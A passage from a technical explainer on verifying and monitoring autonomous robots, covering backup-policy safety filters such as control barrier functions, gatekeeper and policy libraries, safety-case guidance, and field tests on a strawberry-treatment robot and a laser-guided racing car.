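$$G((s \land a) \rightarrow X(s'_1 \lor s'_2 \lor \dots)),$$

where $s'_1, s'_2, \dots$ are the listed next states. The monitor has to remember only the last state and action and compare the new state with the list. Because real actions take time, it also needs a deadline, such as two seconds for the belt to stop. It checks the assumption on which the proof depends, rather than the rule that the proof has already established.

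This doesn't help if the software reports the wrong state. If it reports "belt off" while the belt is running, the new state is on the list and the monitor raises no alarm. Engineers need a second source of information, such as a sensor that measures the belt motor's current. Negri's proposed supervisor would check the perception software for similar problems.

So the claim holds for the safety rules, as long as the table, the planner and the model are correct, but it doesn't hold for the assumptions behind them. A fixed policy makes these assumptions easier to monitor, because the engineers have already listed every outcome they expect.

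Monitors can raise false alarms because sensors sometimes give false readings. If a monitor checks the vehicle ten times a second and one check in a million is wrong, it raises a false alarm about every 28 hours. A fleet of 50 vehicles would have one about every 33 minutes. Requiring several unexpected readings in a row reduces false alarms but delays real alarms.

Engineers also have to decide what the robot should do after an alarm, when they can no longer rely on the model that produced the policy. A ground vehicle can usually cut the power to its wheels and apply a mechanical brake, which works even if most of the model is wrong. A drone that cuts its power falls, so it needs a landing manoeuvre that still works under the conditions that triggered the alarm.

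## What is gained by checking prepared backup manoeuvres during operation?

A drone may need its landing manoeuvre at any position and speed, and near unmapped obstacles. Engineers can prepare the manoeuvre in advance but can't test it in every such situation. With the methods in this section, the robot's computer simulates the prepared manoeuvre many times a second, starting from the current state and including the obstacles that the sensors detect. It restricts the nominal controller so that the manoeuvre stays available.

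Checking backup manoeuvres during operation takes far less computation than precomputing a table, because the computer checks one state at a time instead of all of them. However, nobody knows before operation in which states the check will fail.

### Backup policies and where they end

A *backup policy* is a prepared manoeuvre together with a *terminal safe set*, a set of safe states in which the policy can keep the robot indefinitely. For a wheeled vehicle, the policy may be to brake fully and then hold the brake, and the terminal set is every state in which the vehicle stands still, clear of obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives a hovering quadcopter and a walking robot standing upright as other examples.

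Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, list three conditions for a valid pair:

- every state in the terminal set obeys the safety rules,
- the policy gives only commands that the robot can physically carry out,
- a robot that follows the policy from inside the terminal set never leaves it.

The *recoverable set* contains every state from which the backup policy reaches the terminal set within a fixed time without breaking a safety rule. A robot in this set can always stay in it by following the backup policy. The set is usually smaller than the safe region because it is based on only one manoeuvre. For example, a vehicle that is too close to a wall to stop in time but could still swerve is in the safe region but outside the recoverable set of a braking policy.

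The size of the recoverable set depends on the backup manoeuvre. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) compared recoverable sets with safe regions from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid method described earlier. For a car keeping its lane, a backup policy that held a set speed gave a clearly smaller set than the grid method. With a policy that slowed to a stop and steered more aggressively, the two sets were almost identical. The grid calculation took 37 seconds in advance for this three-variable model and was impossible for a drone model with 16 variables. The backup method needed no advance calculation and took about 33 milliseconds per decision on the drone.

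Finding a valid backup policy can be hard even when the manoeuvre sounds simple. Gacsi and colleagues study a car that brakes with its left and right wheels on surfaces with different grip. Full braking on both sides can spin the car, and equal braking forces lengthen the stopping distance. They note that earlier work mostly relied on physical intuition to choose backup policies and did not always verify the third condition. They construct a small terminal set in which the brakes never reach their limits, and prove that the car stays in it. They have tested the method only in simulation, and it requires the driver's steering angle to change slowly.

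### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* turns "stay in this set" into a limit on the current command. It is a function $h(x)$ that is negative in every unsafe state, and for every state with $h(x) \ge 0$ the robot must have a command that satisfies

$$\dot h + \alpha(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The robot may approach the boundary, but the permitted rate shrinks as it gets closer. At the boundary itself, $h$ may no longer fall, so the robot can't cross.

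The distance to a wall looks like an obvious choice for $h$, but it fails the test. A vehicle that touches the wall at 1 m/s has $h=0$, and no brake can stop the distance from falling further. Chen and colleagues subtract the stopping distance. With a gap $r$, speed $v$ and maximum braking of 1 m/s², this gives the same function as the reachability calculation:

$$h = r - \frac{v^2}{2}.$$

For more complicated robots, the computer simulates the backup policy and sets $h$ to the smallest safety margin along the predicted path or the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set, whichever is smaller.

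### Three filters in front of a wall

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of using a backup policy. Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at 1.5 m/s and its nominal controller would hold that speed. The backup policy is full braking at 1 m/s², which stops the vehicle in 1.125 metres, and the computer decides what to do every 0.1 seconds.

**Backup CBF** (CBF stands for control barrier function) adjusts the command. It looks for the acceleration closest to the nominal one that satisfies the barrier condition. In this example $\dot h = -v(1+u)$, where $u$ is the acceleration. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the condition becomes

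$$u \le \frac{h}{v} - 1.$$

When the wall is 2 metres away, $h$ is 0.875, so the acceleration may be at most −0.42 m/s². The vehicle brakes gently, although the nominal controller commanded no braking. A permitted command always exists, because the backup policy's command satisfies the condition. The filter uses the backup policy only to calculate the limit and doesn't execute it.

**Model predictive shielding** checks each step in advance by simulating 0.1 seconds of the nominal controller followed by the backup policy. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the terminal set, the nominal controller keeps control for that step. Otherwise the backup policy takes over until a later check succeeds. Here the vehicle covers 0.15 metres in one step and then needs 1.125 metres to brake, so the check succeeds if the gap is at least 1.275 metres.

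**gatekeeper** looks for the latest safe moment to switch from the nominal controller to the backup policy. It simulates the nominal controller for various lengths of time, each followed by the backup policy, and keeps the longest time that is safe. With a gap of 2 metres, the vehicle could hold its speed for 0.58 seconds before braking, or 0.5 seconds if the computer tries only multiples of 0.1 seconds.

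| Gap at 1.5 m/s | Backup CBF | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | no change | accept | switch after 1.2 s |
| 2 m | brake at 0.42 m/s² | accept | switch after 0.5 s |
| 1.25 m | brake at 0.92 m/s² | reject, brake fully | brake fully now |

The last row is hypothetical for Backup CBF, which starts to slow the vehicle at 2.625 metres. With $\alpha(h)=5h$, it would start at 1.425 metres and brake harder. A vehicle carrying loose boxes might benefit from the earlier, gentler braking.

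Model predictive shielding and gatekeeper start braking at the same point here because the obstacles are stationary. If the vehicle can brake safely half a second from now, it can also brake safely now, so searching for a later switch to braking gains nothing. When obstacles move, braking may be safe later but not now, so the search can help.

### Why a finite simulation is enough

gatekeeper simulates only a few seconds, but its guarantee has no time limit. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove this in two steps. The simulation shows that the path is safe until it reaches the terminal set, and the backup policy keeps the robot there afterwards. An approved path is therefore safe forever. If a later search finds no new safe path, the robot continues along the last approved one, which is still safe. The robot needs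 one approved path at the start, and from then on it always has one.

Checking backup manoeuvres during operation also limits how much the filter can reduce task performance. An approved path matches the nominal plan exactly until the robot switches to the backup, so any loss comes after the switch, and the computer can calculate an upper bound on that loss while the robot runs. In a simulated formation flight, gatekeeper found nearly optimal paths in about 1% of the time a standard optimisation program needed.

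The argument for model predictive shielding is similar. In Bastani's version, the robot starts in the terminal set and takes a step only if the backup policy can recover from the resulting state. Because the computer tests the recovery each time, engineers don't have to prove that the backup policy is safe, and can even train it by reinforcement learning. A poor backup policy makes the robot slower but not less safe. If the computer runs out of time, it can reject the step.

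### Why judging safety by the backup makes a robot overcautious

Suppose the same vehicle is 1.2 metres from a crossing that is 1.5 metres wide. A heavy trolley will reach the crossing from the side in 3 seconds and can't stop. At its present speed, the vehicle would be across in 1.8 seconds.

Model predictive shielding simulates one more step followed by full braking. The vehicle would stop 7.5 centimetres inside the crossing, in the trolley's path, so the filter rejects the step and the vehicle stops in front of the crossing. gatekeeper also simulates switching to braking later. If the vehicle drives on for 1.1 seconds and then brakes, it stops just beyond the crossing after 2.6 seconds. That path is safe, so the vehicle continues.

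A filter that checks whether the robot could carry out its backup manoeuvre almost immediately will interfere with a safe plan whenever that manoeuvre is temporarily unavailable. Kim and colleagues call this problem *safety evaluation on backup*.

Model predictive shielding is provably a special case of gatekeeper. Both filters run the same test, but model predictive shielding tries only one switching time, the end of the next step. If that time passes the test, gatekeeper will find it too, provided that its search covers it. So gatekeeper leaves the nominal controller's command unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. It also leaves the command unchanged wherever Backup CBF does, except possibly at the edge of the set of states where Backup CBF makes no change.

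The extra freedom gatekeeper allows depends on predicting further ahead. If the trolley arrives after 1.5 seconds instead of 3, it hits the gatekeeper vehicle in the middle of the crossing, while a vehicle using model predictive shielding would be waiting outside. gatekeeper also has to predict what the nominal controller will do over the whole period. This is easy if the controller follows a fixed path, but much harder if it is a neural network reacting to camera images that have not been taken yet.

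### How often each filter interferes

Kim and colleagues simulated two scenarios, with five trials of each. In the first, a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s has to travel along a corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly comes through at 3 m/s, and the only refuge is a pocket in the side wall. The backup policy is to drive to the pocket and wait. In the second, a car drives in a clear motorway lane. A vehicle occupies the next lane, and the backup policy is to change to an empty lane beyond that one.

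| Scenario | Filter | Nominal controller left alone | Reached the goal | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Corridor | model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Corridor | gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms |
| Motorway | Backup CBF | 60.8% | yes | 27.9 ms |
| Motorway | model predictive shielding | 67.5% | yes | 2.6 ms |
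| Motorway | gatekeeper | 100% | yes | 3.6 ms |

In the corridor, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then left, because the computer could verify that a later retreat would still work. On the motorway, the other two filters made the car change lanes unnecessarily.

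gatekeeper's searches are independent of one another, so a computer can run them in parallel. This cut the time in the corridor from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds without changing the robot's behaviour.

Ten trials per filter is a small sample, and both scenarios are ones where switching late helps. The percentages also measure convenience rather than safety. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if its search doesn't look far enough ahead. A search limited to one second would miss the safe path in the crossing example. The search used in the corridor covered ten seconds.

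### What the simulated manoeuvre leaves out

All three filters depend on the simulation matching reality. Bastani assumes that the robot's motion is known and free of random disturbances, and that the robot perceives obstacles accurately. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) explains that gatekeeper approves a path only if it lies within the *perceived safe set*, the space that the sensors currently show to be free. If the sensors miss a shelf, an approved path may lead into it. The paper also lists a hardware experiment in which a quadrotor explored unknown surroundings.

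Chen and colleagues say their method does not handle malicious disturbances well, and in their test with two aircraft, the other aircraft keeps a fixed heading. Smaller errors are easier to allow for. In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2024) simulate the manoeuvre under different disturbances within fixed bounds and base the limit on the worst result. When they treated the errors in their model of a real quadcopter as such disturbances, the filter prevented collisions better than a version that assumed the model was exact. They try only a sample of disturbances, so they may miss the worst case.

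The computer also checks the simulated path only at separate moments. Gacsi and colleagues note that this may weaken the guarantee, and Chen and colleagues explain how to bound the error. In backup CBF, the computer must also estimate how a small change in the current state would alter the margin. Knoedler and colleagues show in a braking example that this estimate can be badly wrong when the computer uses only separate samples. Fitting a smooth curve through the samples removes most of the error.

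### Policy Library CBF: several manoeuvres at once

A single backup manoeuvre can stop being useful when the surroundings change. Braking works poorly on ice, and a robot that stands still in a narrow corridor may block a stretcher. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026, University of Michigan and Toyota) therefore gives the robot a library of *fallback policies*, which are candidate manoeuvres such as braking, reversing or moving off in a particular direction. Unlike a backup policy, a fallback policy doesn't need a terminal safe set.

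At each decision, the computer

1. simulates every policy in the library for a few seconds, in parallel,
2. discards those that would break a safety rule,
3. calculates for each remaining policy which commands satisfy its barrier condition, and discards any policy that permits none,
4. selects the policy that permits the largest range of commands,
5. and applies the command in that range closest to the nominal one.

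For example, if a braking policy permits 30% of all possible accelerations and a left-turn policy permits 70%, the computer selects the left-turn policy. The selected policy only determines the limit. If the nominal command is within that limit, the robot carries it out unchanged and doesn't have to turn left.

The library can also include the nominal controller. The computer then tests the robot's actual plan alongside the alternatives, which reduces the overcaution described above.

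A larger library is more likely to contain a collision-free policy. Suppose some safe manoeuvre would keep the robot at least half a metre from every obstacle. If the library contains a policy whose path stays less than half a metre from that manoeuvre's path, that policy also avoids collisions. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Engineers can't use it to calculate how many policies a particular building requires, because they don't know in advance how much clearance the robot will have.

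### Failures in simulation

Kim and colleagues compared the library with the three filters above and several others, in 100 runs per test:

- **Hospital:** a delivery robot shares corridors with 50 moving people and with two or three stretchers that block the full width. The stretchers move at 3 m/s and the robot at no more than 2.85 m/s, so it has to hide in a room.
- **Icy road:** a car at 10 m/s meets one or two obstacles on a patch of ice. It learns how slippery the ice is only after driving onto it.
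- **Warehouse drone:** a drone flies between waypoints among 16 fixed and 45 moving obstacles, with a simplified model of its motion.
- **Open-space drone:** a drone with a more realistic model flies among 48 moving spheres.

The table shows how often a run ended in a collision or with no permitted command. On the icy road, each single-manoeuvre filter used one of three manoeuvres, chosen beforehand, and the table gives the figure for the best manoeuvre.

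| Filter | Hospital | Icy road | Warehouse drone | Open-space drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 90% | 73% | 77% | 100% |
| gatekeeper | 86% | 76% | 68% | 100% |
| Backup CBF | 98% | 34% | 74% | 15% |
| Policy CBF, one fallback | 100% | 14% | 75% | 1% |
| Multiple Backup CBF | 100% | 0% | 85% | 84% |
| Policy library, smallest correction | 96% | 34% | 82% | 16% |
| Policy Library CBF | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

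In the hospital, another 2% of the runs with Policy Library CBF ran out of time, which leaves a success rate of 86%.

The high failure rates of the first three filters don't contradict their proofs, because Kim and colleagues checked that each backup policy was valid at the start and then changed the conditions until it no longer was. In the hospital, these filters could only make the robot retrace its route, and a faster stretcher was behind it. The test mainly shows that a robot needs a manoeuvre that suits the situation.

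The comparison with the filter in the second-last row is more informative, because that filter has the same library but selects the policy that requires the smallest correction to the nominal command. It failed in 96% of the hospital runs, compared with 12% when the computer selected the policy with the largest range of commands. Kim and colleagues suggest that a rule favouring small corrections keeps the robot on its route until it no longer has enough time or space to get out of the way.

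The results also reverse the ranking in the April review. gatekeeper interfered least in that review, but it failed in every run of the open-space drone test, while Backup CBF failed in 15% of runs. A filter that intervenes late probably has less room to recover when a new obstacle comes into view. In the same test, a single fallback policy failed in only 1% of runs, so the library added very little.

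Zero failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. This result is good enough for comparing algorithms, but a drone flying above a warehouse floor would need evidence of a much lower failure rate.

Policy Library CBF took between 2.5 and 23.4 milliseconds per decision on a laptop. On the icy road, it took 5.9 milliseconds, compared with 494 for Multiple Backup CBF, which solves a separate optimisation problem for each manoeuvre. In the warehouse, increasing the number of flight directions from 4 to 64 reduced failures from 8% to zero, while the time per decision rose only from 13.5 to 23.4 milliseconds.

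### Tests on real machines

Kim and colleagues also ran the filter on a small wheeled rover and a drone. The rover drove between the corners of a 4-by-3-metre area for three minutes while three people walked through it. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s, and its library held 50 policies, each simulated 3 seconds ahead.

The drone made two flights with 20 policies, one among 10 simulated moving spheres and the other among 12. It reached 11 waypoints in each flight, and its onboard computer took about 32 milliseconds per decision.

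These tests show that the method is fast enough for real machines. They provide little evidence about sensing, because a motion-capture system measured the positions of the rover, the people and the drone, and the software supplied the positions of the virtual spheres. A warehouse robot would have to use its own sensors to find people, including anyone behind a shelf.

### Safe for three seconds, or safe for good?

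Following a fallback policy that passes the test would keep the robot safe for the simulated period, but the robot may have no safe option afterwards. A policy such as "drive straight on" can pass even though a collision is already inevitable, if the collision would happen after that period. A reachability calculation that covers too short a time has the same flaw.

A terminal safe set prevents this, since driving straight on doesn't end in a state where the vehicle can remain safe. Kim and colleagues state when their filter is safe for all future time:

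- every policy in the library is a backup policy with a terminal safe set,
- the margin calculated from each simulation is a valid control barrier function,
- the robot starts with a positive margin under at least one policy,
- the robot's dynamics and the safety constraints do not change.

The selected policy then keeps a positive margin, so it is still available at the next decision, and the argument repeats.

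Knoedler and colleagues give another condition for a single policy, and it doesn't require engineers to know a terminal set. The simulation has to be long enough to include the most dangerous moment of the entire future. A braking vehicle among stationary obstacles meets this condition if the simulation runs until the vehicle has stopped. For a policy that keeps moving, engineers would have to show that nothing more dangerous happens after the simulation ends.

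The last condition in the list is the hardest to meet outside a laboratory. When someone steps out from behind a shelf, the safety constraints change, and a manoeuvre that passed the check a moment ago may now fail it. The same problem affects gatekeeper, because its last approved path is safe only if the space along it stays free. Engineers can plan for hidden people, as Janson and colleagues do for hidden obstacles, but the robot then has to slow down at every corner.

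If no policy passes, Policy Library CBF applies the command of the policy with the largest margin, even if that margin is negative. Kim and colleagues call this a best-effort response and don't claim that it is safe. Tumato would report such a state before the vehicle is switched on, whereas a robot with a policy library detects it only after entering it. Engineers can search for such states in simulation beforehand, but they will find only those their test scenarios include.

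## How does a proof about a model become a case for a real robot?

Before anyone switches the vehicle on, Tumato reports any state that has no safe action, but only if that state is in its model. To argue that the real vehicle is safe, engineers need a safety case that connects the proof to the machine, its sensors and the building it works in.

### Seven claims about the factory vehicle

Vermaelen and Holvoet's model makes it fairly clear that a safety case for their factory vehicle would need at least seven claims, though they did not write such a case. The table lists the evidence an assessor would probably want for each claim.

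| Claim | What it means for the running belt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have identified the hazards | the list includes a belt running near people, and everything else that could hurt someone | a hazard analysis such as STPA, with a review by people who know the factory |
| The rules express the hazards | "belt off in the corridor and at the charger" covers every place where a moving belt is dangerous | a review of each rule against its hazard |
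| The model includes every relevant outcome | the stop command always stops the belt | repeated trials, failure records, data on the belt's relay |
| The planner and solver made no errors | every entry obeys the belt rule | a separate program that checks all 32 entries |
| The running code follows the policy | the vehicle sends the command in the table | a test of all 32 states on the vehicle's own computer |
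| The software reports the right state | "belt off" means that the belt is standing still | measured error rates, a second sensor on the belt |
| The vehicle stays in its operating domain | the floor, the layout and the workpieces are those the engineers planned for | site inspections, and checks while the vehicle runs |

The claims about the planner and the running code are the easiest to support. This policy has only 32 entries, so engineers can feed every state to the vehicle's computer and compare the commands with the table, whereas testing normally covers a tiny sample of what a robot might encounter. Testing all 2,688 states of the larger model would take about 45 minutes at one state per second.

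The other five claims are about people, machinery and a building, and nobody can check them exhaustively. All seven also have to be true. If an assessor is 95% sure of each claim, the chance that all seven are true could be as low as 65%, because seven doubts of 5% can add up to 35%. More work on the proof does little good while another claim is in greater doubt.

### The University of York's guidance

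*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the work on a safety case into eight stages. It covers autonomous systems in general, from delivery robots to insulin pumps. The factory examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the guidance.

| Stage | What the engineers do | Example for the factory vehicle |
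|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | define where, when and for what the robot may operate | list the floors, doors, workpieces and people it will meet |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | combine a situation with each decision the robot could make | the vehicle leaves a workstation with its belt running |
| 3. Safe operating concept | state how the robot as a whole must behave | the belt runs only at workstations |
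| 4. Safety requirements | divide this among the parts of the robot | the belt sensor must measure motion |
| 5. Design | justify the design, including backups and monitors | add a second belt sensor of a different type |
| 6. Hazardous failures | search the design for dangers it has introduced | the position estimate is believable but wrong |
| 7. Operation outside the context | plan for conditions the robot was not built for | someone has spilled oil in the corridor |
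| 8. Verification | show by tests or proofs that the robot meets its requirements | Tumato's proof, and the test of all 32 states |

In the second stage, engineers compare the real situation with the one in the software's records. For a vehicle at a workstation, the main combinations are these:

| Real belt | Software's record | Decision | Result | Does the policy prescribe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
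| running | running | drive into the corridor | hazard | no |
| running | stopped | drive into the corridor | hazard | yes |
| stopped | running | send the stop command again | delay | yes |
| stopped | stopped | drive into the corridor | safe | yes |

The proof removes the hazard in the top row but not the one below, where the software has reported the wrong state.

For every stage, Hawkins and colleagues supply an *argument pattern*, a template with blanks for the particular robot, its hazards and its evidence. They draw the patterns in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to link each claim to the claims and documents that support it. The top claim is that the robot is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument below it covers operation inside the defined context and operation outside it separately. Black squares mark where engineers must also justify confidence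 in a document, for instance by arguing that the list of hazards is complete.

The pattern for formal proofs, in stage 8, requires four things:

- the formal properties hold in the model,
- the properties capture the intent of the safety requirement,
- the model represents the robot and its surroundings well enough,
- the people who did the analysis worked in a trustworthy way.

Tumato establishes that the properties hold in the model, and the engineers have to argue that they also hold on the real robot. Hawkins and colleagues value proofs because a proof covers an entire model, whereas tests cover only samples. But they advise using formal methods "with caution" and together with testing, since the simplifications in a model of a complicated robot are hard to justify.

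The first version appeared in July 2022. According to the change history, version 1.1 mainly revises stage 8, where it changes the names and descriptions of the documents and updates the argument pattern. The remaining changes are minor, and the history gives no reasons for any of them. (Some claim numbers in the text of stage 8 don't match its diagrams, so a team should check both.)

SACE relies on a definition of "sufficiently safe" that it does not provide. It deals with one robot at a time, although several vehicles may share the factory floor. Its activities end before the robot goes into service. Its examples are short, and Hawkins and colleagues say that planned case studies will provide fuller ones. The guidance usefully lists what to argue, but it contains no data on whether robots with such a safety case have fewer accidents.

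### When the robot leaves its operating domain

The factory vehicle looks up the same actions on an oily floor as on a clean one, because its model has no variable for oil. Another component has to detect the change.

Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider what happens when the robot approaches the boundary of its domain from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case, the robot may detect the boundary too early or too late, or detect one where there is none. Its assessment may also switch rapidly between "inside" and "outside". Often the robot has no sensor for the relevant condition and needs a substitute measurement. In one of their examples, an autonomous car's domain has a rainfall limit, and the car treats its wipers switching to rapid as a sign that it is near that limit. The factory vehicle could use wheel slip as a sign of an oily floor,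 although it would have to drive onto the oil first.

The engineers then draw a diagram with four states, since the robot may be inside or outside its domain and may or may not be driving itself. The robot should avoid the state in which it drives itself outside the domain, or leave it quickly. For that state, the engineers choose a *minimum risk strategy*, such as going back, stopping or handing control to a person.

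Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an autonomous car after taking over control. A vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s travels more than 50 metres in that time, so the factory vehicle should stop its belt and wheels before calling someone.

### A robot among strawberry plants

In *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS* (robots and autonomous systems), Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025) apply most of these steps to a field robot. The robot treats strawberry plants in plastic tunnels with ultraviolet (UVC) light, which controls mildew but can injure people's eyes. Their method includes both model checking before operation and monitoring during operation. In a survey they cite, only 8% of the relevant papers combined the two.

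The hazard analysis used HAZOP, a structured review in which experts look for ways an operation could deviate from the plan. In one critical scenario, the robot is moving from the end of one row to the next with its lamp on and fails to detect someone approaching.

Adam, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, had modelled this scenario in PRISM. They divided the robot's surroundings into a green zone more than 7 metres away, a yellow zone from 3 to 7 metres, and a red zone within 3 metres, and counted any entry into the red zone as an injury. They assumed that a normal detector recognises a person with probability 0.4 in the green zone and 0.7 in the yellow zone, and that a high-performance detector does so with probability 0.99 in both.

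In a simplified case where someone walks straight towards the robot and the detector has one chance to detect them in each zone, the normal detector misses them both times with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, compared with 0.01% for the high-performance detector. The PRISM model also includes how cautious people are, so engineers can compare the benefits of a better detector and better warnings.

The later work concentrates on the robot's *safety controller*, which receives detections and chooses a response. Its requirements amount to a policy with six entries:

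| Person | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | sound an alarm | sound an alarm, slow down | lamp off, stop |
| Untrained | sound an alarm, slow down | lamp off, stop | lamp off, stop |

In the design, one controller passes each detection to three others, which control the lamp, speed and alarm. Adam and colleagues modelled all four in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. They wrote a specification that permits only the responses in the table, each within two time units of the detection. The model checker FDR compared every possible sequence of events and clock ticks in the design with those the specification permits. It also checked that the design never gets stuck and always responds to the same detection in the same way.

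Every check passed within seconds, and FDR found no counterexample. Adam and colleagues present early discovery of design problems as an advantage of their method, but this case contains no example of such a discovery.

The result also assumes that at least one time unit passes between detections. Two people in the same camera image would violate this assumption, unless the software reported them one after the other. The deadline also can't be judged until its length in seconds is known. If a time unit is one second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres before the lamp has to be off, enough to get from the middle of the yellow zone well into the red one.

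The controller also relies on the camera to distinguish trained people from untrained ones. If the software classifies a visitor 5 metres away as trained, the robot sounds its alarm and slows down but leaves the lamp on, as the specification requires. The detector's classification accuracy was 94% in laboratory tests, above the team's minimum of 70%, but those tests were indoors, while the robot treats the plants at night in a tunnel.

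To monitor the robot during operation, Adam and colleagues wrote requirements in FRET, a tool that uses structured English. A second tool, Ogma, turned these into monitors, written in C, that run alongside the robot's other software. If a monitor detects a violation, the robot can stop, sound an alarm or switch to a safe state. The team deployed the robot in a tunnel with simulated treatment but does not report how often the monitors raised an alarm.

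They name prediction as the next step. Science Norway's *How agricultural robots can revolutionise sustainable farming*, an opinion piece about the same university's robots, describes a predictive monitor as already in use. The monitor estimates whether the robot is approaching a state in which it can no longer obey a safety rule.

### A verified car that hit the wall

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) directly compares a proof with the behaviour of the hardware, in this case a small racing car. The strawberry robot's published results include no such comparison. A neural network steers the car along a corridor with right-angled turns, using 21 distance readings from a laser scanner. The car's top speed is about 2.4 m/s.

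Their proof shows that the car never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall during seven seconds of driving, including one turn, from any starting point within a 20-centimetre range. The model calculates each laser reading from the positions of the car and the walls.

Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 such networks, and their verification tool completed a proof for seven. The tool ran out of time or crashed on the other five, which doesn't mean that those networks were unsafe. The researchers then drove the real car in a corridor of the same dimensions, ten times per network with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table gives the total number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

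| Networks | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the shiny surfaces uncovered, one verified network hit a wall in all ten runs, and another did so in eight runs. When a shiny surface deflects a laser beam, the scanner reports open space where there is a wall, and the model didn't include such readings. The proof was correct, but the claim that the sensors report the right state was false.

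Even with the surfaces covered, the networks with a proof crashed in 6 of 70 runs. The test counted only contact with a wall as a failure, a looser standard than the 30-centimetre distance required in the proof. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to reflections they could not eliminate.

They also conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in the covered corridor, but their figures don't really support this, because the networks without a proof did about as well as those with one. The training algorithm made a much bigger difference. With the surfaces uncovered, the six networks trained with TD3 avoided the walls in 54 of 60 runs, and the six trained with DDPG in only 22 of 60.

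They reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five laser readings near the turn, but could not train a network to handle the missing readings. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studies the same car and classifies the reflections as adversarial noise.

Hawkins and colleagues advise engineers to record what walls and doors are made of, because laser scanners can also fail to detect translucent material.

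### Weak points in the factory argument

The factory vehicle's software has to turn a continuous position into one of four locations. Suppose a line on the floor marks the edge of workstation 2, and the position estimate can be wrong by 5 centimetres. A vehicle slightly short of the line may then count as being at the workstation, where the policy permits a running belt. To prevent this, the software can report "workstation 2" only when the estimate is at least 5 centimetres past the line. Otherwise, the vehicle counts as being in the corridor, where the rule is stricter. Engineers have to choose the cautious value separately for each variable. For the load, it is probably "loaded", because a vehicle that wrongly counts as empty might take on a second workpiece.

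Missing outcomes are harder to deal with, and adding them to the model can make the policy worse. Suppose the engineers add "the belt keeps running" as a possible outcome of the stop command. If the vehicle is in the corridor with its belt on, the stop command no longer passes Tumato's check, because one of its outcomes is still unsafe. Driving to workstation 2 with the belt running passes if arrival is its only listed outcome. The planner would then replace a command that almost always works with a long drive past people while the belt is running. If the drive can also fail, and no other action is certain to restore safety, there is no policy.

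As with brake failure, the engineers should leave this outcome out of the model and make it unlikely, for instance by adding a second switch that cuts the belt's power. The safety case must then state that the proof assumes the stop command works, and give evidence for how rarely both switches fail.

Timing causes trouble because the factory model doesn't include it. Suppose the belt coasts for half a second after its motor switches off, but the software reports "off" as soon as it has sent the command. A vehicle that accelerates from rest at 1 m/s² covers 12.5 centimetres in that time. If it started 10 centimetres from the corridor, it enters with its belt still moving, even though every entry in the table is correct. A sensor that measures the belt's motion would solve this.

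Finally, the vehicle changes after the engineers have finished. Suppose it estimates its position from the rotation of its wheels, which have worn from 100 to 99 millimetres in diameter. After driving 20 metres down a corridor, it is 20 centimetres short of its estimated position, four times the margin at the workstation. A laser scanner would normally correct this error, unless someone has moved the shelves it uses as landmarks. Adam and colleagues include a step for such changes, in which engineers revise the models and requirements using records of near misses and unexpected situations.

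### Margins, trials and statistics

The simplest way to handle most of these problems is to add a conservative margin. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h. Because its measurements are imprecise, the drone uses a single limit of 12 km/h, which means some lost flying time. But a margin covers only errors smaller than itself. A deflected laser beam can cause an error of metres, and a margin that large would leave the racing car no room to drive.

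Engineers can look for missing outcomes by running each action many times and comparing the results with the list. If 3,000 dockings produce no unlisted outcome, they can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below 0.1% per docking. A vehicle that docks 200 times a day could still have one about every five days. Trials with new wheels and clean sensors are also of limited value for a vehicle that has run for two years.

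Statistical bounds on perception errors have the same weakness, and they also depend on whether engineers count errors per image or per crossing. If the strawberry robot's camera takes ten images a second, someone who crosses the 4-metre yellow zone at 1.6 m/s appears in 25 of them. If errors in successive images were independent, a detector with 94% accuracy would almost never miss the person in all 25. But if the person is crouching behind a plant, the detector may miss them in every image for the same reason. The simplified figure of 0.01% for the high-performance detector also assumes independent errors.

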